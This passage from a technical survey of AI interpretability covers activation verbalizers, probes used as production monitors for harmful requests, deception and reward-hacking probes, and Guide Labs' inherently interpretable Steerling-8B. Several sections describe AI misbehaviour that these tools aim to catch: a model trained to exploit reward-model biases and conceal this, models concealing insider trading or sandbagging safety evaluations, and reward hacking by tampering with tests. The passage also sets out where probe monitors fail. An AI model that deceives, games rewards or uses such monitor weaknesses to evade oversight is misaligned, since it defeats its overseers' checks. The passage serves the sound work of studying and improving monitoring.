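| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage on average. In a second control, the team trained a model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations and had another model answer from the rebuilt text. This two-step method matched LIT on most kinds of question. Good scores on such questions therefore don't show that a method extracts anything from the activations beyond the input text.

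A better test uses facts that the target model has learned but that are absent from both the text and the verbalizer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people. Both methods scored 0 when the attributes were also invented, such as made-up foods. When the attributes were real but shuffled among the people, the verbalizers' answers fitted the original, stereotypical pairings better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

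They then reversed the test, so that only the verbalizer had learned about the fictional people. LIT gave the "correct" attribute 12–45% of the time, although the target had never learned it. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because the verbalizer had apparently learned at most ten possible values for each attribute, but the target's activations should not have contained any of these attributes.

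The secret-word results are more encouraging because the word was absent from the text and the oracle had never trained on activations from those models. However, the secrets were ordinary words like "moon", which an oracle can already name, whereas an invented food is a string it has never seen. This may explain much of the difference between 21% and 0%.

Another control subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text. This should cancel most of what the two activations share, including much of the information about the input. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to these differences and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

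Anthropic's auditing game shows why the source of an explanation can be hard to identify. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, then taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that automated investigators with an NLA found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with under 3% with other tools. The NLA's training text didn't include the documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model and inherited what that model had learned from them. An explanation that names the motive might therefore come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. Both reveal something about the altered model, but only the activation shows what it was computing at that moment.

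Bazzani and Mossing compared explanations with the text more directly. They prompted Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA explanations than when given the text. The information was in the text, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 extracted it much more accurately from the text alone. Qwen's activations evidently contained conclusions that were missing from its answers.

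Explanations have been less useful for predicting what a model would have done under different conditions. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. A judge had to decide from an NLA explanation whether a wrong choice was due to the mark. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised the score after the first 100 steps. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations from one run may contain little information about what would happen in another.

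## Probes as monitors of models in use

A company can also use a probe to monitor live requests, or a model's own output, for signs of harm. The company judges the probe by how much harm it catches, how often it raises false alarms and how much it costs to run. Whether the model uses the information the probe detects matters less here. A probe that detects only a correlate of harm is still useful as long as the correlation holds in the traffic it monitors, but the correlation often breaks down when the texts change.

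### Why probes are cheap

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads and judges every request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this can double the cost of running a model if the judge is about as capable as the model itself. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost, because the model already computes its activations in order to answer and the only extra work is multiplying them by the probe's weights.

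A probe gives each token a score, s = w·h + b, but a monitor needs one verdict for the whole text. There are three common ways to combine, or pool, the scores of n tokens:

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum = the largest of s₁, …, sₙ

attention = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hᵢ)

The vector q, learned together with w, gives more weight to tokens that look relevant. Suppose ten tokens of a request describe an attack and score 5 each, while every other token scores −1. If q·h is 5 for the attack tokens and 0 for the rest, each attack token gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. The monitor raises an alarm if the pooled score is above 0.

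| Length of request | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.9 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | −1.0 | −1.0 | 5 |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens misses a ten-token attack in a thousand tokens of other text. Weighting the average by attention detects the attack at that length but not in a million tokens, where the small weights of ordinary tokens add up to far more than the large weights of the ten attack tokens. Taking the maximum score detects the attack at any length. However, if one harmless token in 100,000 scores above 0, this method will raise a false alarm on 0.02% of harmless 20-token requests and on practically every harmless million-token request.

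A compromise is to average the scores within every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and take the highest average. A window with one stray token at 5 and nine tokens at −1 averages −0.4, which is below the cutoff, while a window of ten attack tokens at 5 still averages 5.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and their co-authors at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a hard category because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The team trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, using activations from a layer halfway through the model. They also chose each probe's cutoff on short prompts. Then they tested the probes on attacks hidden in large amounts of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. These are some of the error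 rates, in per cent:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 44.0 |
| Attention within rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
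| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The mean and attention probes perform acceptably on short prompts but are nearly useless on long ones, much as in the toy example. Using the maximum instead catches every long attack but flags 44% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also fixes the problem, but takes 22 times the resources. The team preferred the windows, which only need short prompts for training.

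On a weighted average of all the tests, the windowed probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using both together gave the lowest error, although the error bars were wide. In this setup, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes those with middling scores, about 8% of the total, to the language model. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into Gemini. A determined adversary can defeat probes, so they can't be the only safeguard.

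### False alarms when harm is rare

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% sounds low, but it means 7,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

hits = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the probe flags a share t of the harmful requests and a share f of the harmless ones, then

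share of alerts that are real = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half the alerts to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about one in 10,500. If a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless texts, we can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, so we would need more than 31,000 harmless texts to confirm that a probe is that good. Kramár and colleagues' test set had about 33,000 ordinary short prompts, but many academic tests have a few hundred.

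A second check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. If a language model also catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, it reduces the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and keeps about 90 of the 95 harmful requests the probe caught. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same difficult texts, so the actual gain would be smaller.

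Choosing the cutoff is partly a judgment about which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In an earlier version, they used a ratio of fifty to one. With that ratio, the windowed design raised false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks, about twice as many as with the ten-to-one ratio.

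A probe's AUROC depends neither on the cutoff nor on how common harm is, so it can't show by itself how many harmful cases a monitor will catch or how many of its alarms will be false. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning an online purchase. A language model checked each agent's report to the user against the record of what the agent had done, and labelled the misleading reports. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the cutoff set for 1% false alarms, it caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

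Those percentages also understate how often the probe would flag an honest run, since they count false alarms per turn and the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. Zhang and colleagues also replayed Gemini transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The probe could therefore detect only deception that had left traces in the transcript.

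### Training with few positive examples

When a harm is rare, there are few examples of it to train a probe on. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether adding many harmless examples helps when there are only one to ten harmful ones. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails, using 1,750 negative examples, and dishonest answers, using 340. They compared these with probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

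The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. The extra negatives probably helped because a few negatives give little information about how much ordinary texts vary, and a probe can then respond to this variation instead of the property it is supposed to detect.

Doubling the number of positive examples by having a language model write more also helped, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the number by ten or twenty this way made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the artificial examples.

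The results are weaker than the title suggests. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the extra negatives slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate on text messages, which the spam probes had not been trained on. Tyagi and Heimersheim themselves warn that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

### Apollo Research's deception probes

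For deception, researchers can avoid the shortage by manufacturing examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research did this in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the beginning of the same factual statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the …". They record the activations at each token of the statement except the last five and train a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model received. Leaving out the end matters because that is where the statement turns out to be true or false. The probe is meant to detect the intention to deceive, rather than the difference between true and false statements that truth probes learn.

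The probe transferred surprisingly well. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that it detected 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, roughly matching the performance of the probe in the million-request example. But it also flagged some honest responses, and probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

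Natarajan and colleagues used the same method to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest replies, the probe's average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model lies under pressure about facts it can otherwise state correctly, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank the lies as more honest than the honest answers.

To find out what made the difference, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

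They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or giving in to pressure. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but that is an upper limit, since they chose the probes after seeing the test results. Probes trained on examples from the same distribution as the test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So a linear probe can separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly when trained on similar ones, though it may rely partly on quirks of the dataset.

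Other lie detectors have the same weakness. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that on an earlier benchmark, standard detectors often failed to generalize from one type of lie to another. This happened especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie, which is when a probe is most needed.

An average score can hide this kind of failure. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. On Qwen3-8B its AUROC was 0.81, against 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text. The probe missed 47% of the wrong answers where the model could still have recovered, but 81% of those where a single step had ruined the attempt. A probe trained differently on the same activations gave the second kind lower scores than the first.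 No single probe located the ruinous step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning.

### Why a direction depends on its prompts

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to find it. The study tested directions for evaluation awareness, which researchers usually find by taking a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that sound like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of framing, paired them in all 36 ways, and used the same tasks with every framing.

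Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37.

The difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts reflects everything that differs on average between the groups. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents being tested, and the other two represent features of wording. One pair of framings might give the direction (1, 1.3, 0) and another (1, 0, 1.3). Both include the concept of being tested, but their cosine similarity is only 1/(1 + 1.69) = 0.37. In new prompts, the second coordinate may vary for reasons unrelated to testing, and a change in it affects the first direction's score more than an equal change in the concept does. More examples with the same framing don't help, because they only make the estimate of (1, 1.3,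 0) more precise. Averaging the two directions gives (1, 0.65, 0.65), where the concept is the largest component, and averaging over more framings would shrink the other components further.

The choice of framing can reverse a conclusion. Noël paired one test framing with each of three framings for ordinary use, on four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Depending on the ordinary-use framing, the correlation between model size and the awareness score was +0.94, −0.02 or −0.82. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Four models are very few, and the exact figures changed in two other model families, but the sign of the correlation still depended on the framing.

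A classifier that used only word counts could also separate the two classes in the standard test set for this concept, with an AUROC of 0.993, because most of the "test" prompts are multiple-choice questions and those in the other class are ordinary requests. A direction can therefore score well without representing anything about evaluation. Noël concludes only that scores from a single framing can't be used to compare models, and leaves open whether models have such a representation. A company monitoring one model doesn't need that comparison, but it still needs to train its probe on prompts with varied wording and test it on the kind of traffic it will monitor.

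### Goodfire's reward-hacking probes

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes for it that use a difference-of-means direction computed from simple artificial examples of code. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. These included a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in real use, and one about an image-conversion program that hid information it would need later. Neither looks much like the code examples, which is some evidence that the direction represents more than a coding pattern.

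Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three common benchmarks for agents, using a definition broad enough to include copying a remembered solution. When hacking is this common, few alerts are false. If half of 1,000 runs involve hacking, a probe that catches 95% of them at a 1% false-positive rate produces 475 hits and 5 false alarms. Monitoring training runs for a common fault is therefore much easier than searching user traffic for a rare one. An alert is also useful even when nobody blocks anything, because it can point developers to a broken task.

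Goodfire also reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire has a commercial interest in both claims. Lowering a monitor's cutoff also makes it catch more cases, but it causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison requires monitors with the same false-alarm rate.

Probes can also flag problems sooner. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) points out that a language model judging outputs needs a finished response, whereas a probe can flag a problem while the model is still writing. The paper recommends using both, with the probe as an early warning and the judge to check the result.

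## Models built to be interpretable and models explained after training

All the methods so far try to explain trained models that nobody designed to be understood. Some researchers think people should build interpretable models from the start instead.

### Lipton's tests

The dispute is confusing partly because people use "interpretable" to mean several things. They also want interpretability for different reasons, as Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. They may want to decide whether to trust a model, learn about causes, predict how the model will perform in new conditions, inform their own decisions, or check that the model's decisions are fair. A method that serves one of these aims can be useless for another.

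Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model. He said the division was not absolute. Probing is post hoc, but researchers who edit activations are trying to find out how the model works.

He described three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it reaches a single solution. Here are the three tests for a linear probe with 4,096 weights and a language model with eight billion, at ten seconds per multiplication:

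| Test | Linear probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | about 11 hours by hand | about 2,500 years per token |
| Decomposable | no, unless the coordinates have meanings | no |
| Algorithmically transparent | yes, since its loss has no false minima | no |

How simple a model must be to count as simulatable depends on the person, but *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), following Lipton, notes that this ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude in model size. People could disagree about whether a probe is simulatable, but a language model is clearly too large.

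Linear probes usually fail the second test, though people often call them interpretable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) states that every input to a decomposable model must be readily interpretable, and a probe's inputs are coordinates of an activation, which usually mean nothing individually. A probe on sparse autoencoder features comes closer to passing, to the extent that the features' labels are right. Even a probe that passed all three tests would make only its own calculation transparent, not how the language model computed the activation.

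Later authors have loosened the third test. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a model passes if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Any language model with published weights would pass, because anyone can write down its arithmetic.

### Rudin's argument

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail and medical treatment, and use interpretable models instead. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, it could replace it. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases. For example, if an explanation matches a bail model's decisions 90% of the time, one defendant in ten gets an account of a decision the model didn't make, and defendants can't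 tell whether their own explanation is wrong.

Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. On data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences, short lists of rules often predict about as well as complicated models.

Her argument is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but weaker against a probe, which is used to answer one question about an activation rather than to reproduce the model's behaviour. And because no one can replace a language model with a short list of rules, the original is still needed even when the explanations are imperfect.

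The restriction to high stakes also matters. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), a review for physicists, treats interpretability as something a designer chooses according to the task. A network that only speeds up an existing simulation can remain largely a black box, because physicists can compare its output with the simulation's. A defendant has no comparable way to check a bail decision.

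### Formal definitions

Neither Lipton nor Rudin gave a mathematical definition of an interpretable model. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose one. Let m be the model, h a person's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the person's terms. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

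In their example, a model receives two features of a picture of a digit, which translate as "is a one" and "is red". For a zero that isn't red, the features are (0, 0) and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person can instead translate the features first, into "not a one, not red", and reach the same answer by working out for themselves that the digit is even.

Under this definition, a model can be interpretable to one person and not to another, and it can be partly interpretable if the routes agree only for some inputs. Checking every input is infeasible even for a picture of 100 black or white pixels, which has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. But if ten yes-or-no concepts contain all the information that matters for the output, there are only 1,024 cases to check. The definition also compares only results, so a model could satisfy it while reaching its answers in a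 way the person would never recognise.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, say more about the inside of the model. They set three conditions for users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time:

- The model and the user must agree on what each concept means.
- Fixing the concepts must fix the output, so nothing outside them can change it.
- The model must combine concepts in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

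They claim that a model can meet these conditions without losing expressive power, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how models are designed. They also report interpretable language models that perform as well as opaque equivalents. They acknowledge that the conditions are assumptions. A different kind of user would need different conditions.

### A language model with concepts built in

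Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test of the idea so far in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. They wanted users to be able to find out which parts of the input mattered for any output, which concepts were responsible for it, and which training texts resemble it.

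To measure how much an input token matters, one compares the output with and without it. Ordinary models never see a missing token in training, so their response to one may be meaningless. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar way to represent "nothing here". (The method the team uses moves gradually from the mask's vector to the token's, through blends of the two that don't occur in training, so the difficulty hasn't entirely gone.)

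The search for similar training texts is the weakest of the three. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the texts it finds influenced the output. They say that similarity should reflect the model's own representations, but their index holds vectors from another model, and a small network translates between the two.

The concepts are the main innovation. They build on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, then computes its answer from those concepts. Steerling has a similar stage between its last layer and its output layer, which splits the final activation h into three parts:

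h = k + u + ε

The known part k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts. The unknown part u is a weighted sum of vectors for another 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each token. Because the output layer is linear, the score of any token y splits the same way:

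score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the output layer's row of weights for y. Suppose h = (3, 2) and the row for "goal" is (1, 0.5):

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sports", strength 0.9, direction (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Unlabelled concept, strength 0.8, direction (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Residual | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.8 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.0 |

The contributions would add up exactly with any vectors in the first two rows, because the residual makes up the difference. One can split an ordinary model's activations just as exactly, using a sparse autoencoder and its reconstruction error. Steerling differs in its training, which uses labels to train the model to recognize which concepts occur in each passage, penalizes the unknown part for repeating the known part, and switches off the residual at random so that the model relies on it less.

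The split also covers only the last step. The rest of the network, which has about 96% of the parameters, determines how strong each concept is. A user can see that "sports" raised the score of "goal", but not why "sports" was active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### Do the labels fit?

Because 1.35 trillion tokens are too many to label by hand, the team had a language model tag 44 million passages. They then grouped the tags into clusters, had a language model name each cluster, and trained a classifier to label the rest of the text. A name produced this way can sound sensible even if the cluster has no common theme.

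In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evidence for an interpretability method. The most demanding test has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test has people do a simplified task. The least demanding test involves no people and relies on a proxy, such as the number of rules in a model.

In a study of the second kind, Madsen and colleagues showed people only the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. People found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. Other participants then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts got 2.72 or less.

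So most of the names suit the texts. To test indirectly whether they also suit Steerling's internal variables, the team had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its vector promotes. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning. A variable can also carry more information than its name suggests. In the team's example, a "sports" variable might hold hidden information about gender. Each variable's contribution would still be calculated correctly, but the explanation would be misleading.

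In a harder test, the team steered the model with the concepts' own vectors. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts tested, mostly less frequent ones, never became active however strongly the team steered. Building concepts into the model was evidently not enough to make them work as controls. Further training, part of it on this task, raised the combined score for concept and fluency from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about what prompting had achieved with the earlier version.

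### What it costs

On seven benchmarks, Steerling's base model averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged about 58%. After instruction tuning, Steerling scored about 12 points below the average of five such models on a different set of tests. Madsen and colleagues stress that the other base models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This difference makes Steerling's scores respectable, but it also means the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

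A better comparison is between the same network trained with and without the concept stage. Madsen and colleagues did this for small models and concluded that the concept stage reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. Loss even fell faster with compute in the models that had the concept stage. But that stage holds nearly 90% of the parameters in a model built on a 10-million-parameter network, compared with 4% in Steerling, so it puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. They acknowledge that this steepens the trend. Comparing Steerling with a version trained on the same data without the concept stage would measure the effect directly.

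### The part nobody can read

To measure how much of the output passes through concepts, Madsen and colleagues use

concept contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

This is 2.2/4.0 = 0.55 in the "goal" example. Steerling scores 0.88 before instruction tuning and 0.89 after, so the residual looks fairly small.

However, the measure can overstate how interpretable a model is, because it counts the unlabelled concepts, which are three quarters of the total, as fully as the labelled ones. If "sports" contributed 0.4 to "goal" and the unlabelled concept 1.8, the result would still be 0.55. The measure also ignores cancellation. If the known part adds 5 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, although the entire net score comes from the residual.

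The team kept the residual, which also matters to performance. Removing it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the concept contribution to 1 by construction but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Random guessing would score about 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

Steerling therefore fails the second condition of Barbiero and colleagues, because the labelled concepts alone do not determine the output. Somebody still has to work out, after training, what each unlabelled concept means. This is post hoc interpretation, with the same difficulties as naming the features of a sparse autoencoder. Instruction tuning also increased the measure of overlap between the labelled and unlabelled concepts from 1.55 to 2.86.

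### Why people still need post hoc methods

The simplest argument for post hoc methods is that nobody built the models in wide use to be interpretable. Most of them generate text from left to right and were trained only to predict text and to produce responses their trainers rate highly. Anyone who wants to know what such a model represents has to work with its existing activations. Madsen and colleagues say their method can also guide the fine-tuning of an existing model, though with weaker guarantees.

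Their main objection to probes is that ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model uses what a probe can decode. That is true, but researchers can test for use afterwards. Li and colleagues did this by editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and the model's moves changed to match. Such a test covers only the cases tried, whereas Steerling's arithmetic holds for every output. But the arithmetic covers only the final step, and Steerling's team still had to run experiments to discover that many concepts didn't respond to steering.

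Like supervised probes, a built-in library is also limited to concepts that someone chose in advance. Steerling's concepts mostly describe the content of passages. The first stage of training alone took 320 processors about three weeks, so few users could repeat it to add a concept. Users who need another concept would do better to collect labelled examples and train a probe on Steerling's activations.

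## Competing standards for understanding a trained model

Lipton asked what people mean by "interpretable", and Rudin asked when they should insist on it. Researchers who study ordinary trained models also disagree about what counts as understanding one. Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a subject is singular or plural, with 95% accuracy. Some would count that as a result about the model. Others would first want evidence that the model uses the information, or a full account of how it picks a verb. Still others would ask what anyone can do with the probe.

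### Decoding a known concept

The most permissive standard requires only that a probe can recover the property. Belinkov writes that if the probe performs well, researchers say the model has learned information relevant to the property.

Philosophers have long held similar views. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. The paper argues that if representation requires only this, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world, and probes are the right way to check whether they do.

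An account of representation has to allow for error, since a model can surely treat a noun as a verb. Information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense does not allow for it, because nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one.

### Harding's criteria for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for an activation to represent a part of speech, and to get it wrong. Harding proposes three criteria:

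- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

A probe that predicts the property well on new text meets the first criterion. To test whether the model uses the information, the experimenter edits the activation so that predictions from probes for the property become less certain, while predictions from probes for other properties stay roughly the same. Harding measures uncertainty by entropy. If a probe's prediction goes from 90% "singular" to 70%, its entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits, which is enough to count as less certain.

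The model's output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Removing information about grammatical number should move both towards 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, its output might be worse, but "was" is also singular, so the edit would have damaged something else.

The test for misrepresentation is to correct a suspected mistake in the model's representation and see whether its output improves. If pushing the activation for "waltzes" towards "noun" makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the explanation that BERT had misrepresented the word. Harding notes that language researchers have paid little explicit attention to this kind of error. The Othello experiments, for example, mostly replaced a correct representation of the board with a different one. Harding's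 test would instead be to correct a board the model had represented wrongly and check whether its moves improved.

Nobody knows how a model's later layers decode an activation, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers. Ideally, an edit to the activation should affect every plausible stand-in, which in practice means training several probes. Control tasks then gain a new purpose, which is to identify probes that look up memorised labels, since these are poor stand-ins if the later layers don't work that way.

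Iterative nullspace projection, the eraser in amnesic probing, falls short of this ideal. It considers only linear probes, and it makes them as uncertain as possible when a smaller change would do, which can disturb other properties. Harding suggests editing by gradient descent on a loss that also protects those properties:

loss = CE(z, g(h′)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′))

Here h is the original activation and h′ the edited one. CE is cross-entropy, g is the probe for the target property, and z is the label the experimenter wants g to give. Each g_Y is a probe for another property, and λ_Y is that property's weight. The first term favours edits that change the target property, and the others penalise side effects. Canby and colleagues measure roughly these two things with their scores for completeness and for preserving the other noun.

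Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as a definition, and says that experiments can support them to different degrees. The criterion of misrepresentation is the most disputed. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a blog post, objects that mutual information can't explain how a model could be wrong by its own standards. A model that continues a flat-earther's essay with a falsehood is predicting the next word well. Harding avoids this problem by first choosing a task and then judging errors relative to it. That makes the test workable, but the same activation may then be wrong for answering truthfully and right for continuing the essay.

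*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps criteria similar to the other two but drops the requirement that error be possible. It argues that a test for representation doesn't need this requirement, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief

A truth probe needs a more demanding standard, because people hope to use it to learn what a model believes. We can infer a person's beliefs from the bets they accept, but a language model can't collect the winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, inspect and edit its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs there. They set four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to some degree.

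| Requirement | What it demands | Evidence from truth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly correct values on claims the model should know | 83% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on Llama 2 |
| Coherence | opposite values for a claim and its negation, and the same value for a paraphrase | the same kind of classifier fell to 37–46% on negated statements |
| Uniformity | one way of decoding for all subjects | probes trained on number comparisons transferred to Spanish translations, but truth directions differed between kinds of statement |
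| Use | the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief | edits changed answers from "false" to "true" |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but it is hard to say what a system trained on much of the internet should reasonably believe. Requiring accuracy also limits testing to settled questions, although people most want a model's view on unsettled ones.

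Researchers can test whether a model's answers are coherent without knowing which ones are correct. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Contrast-consistent search relies on this constraint, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that many properties other than truth can also satisfy it.

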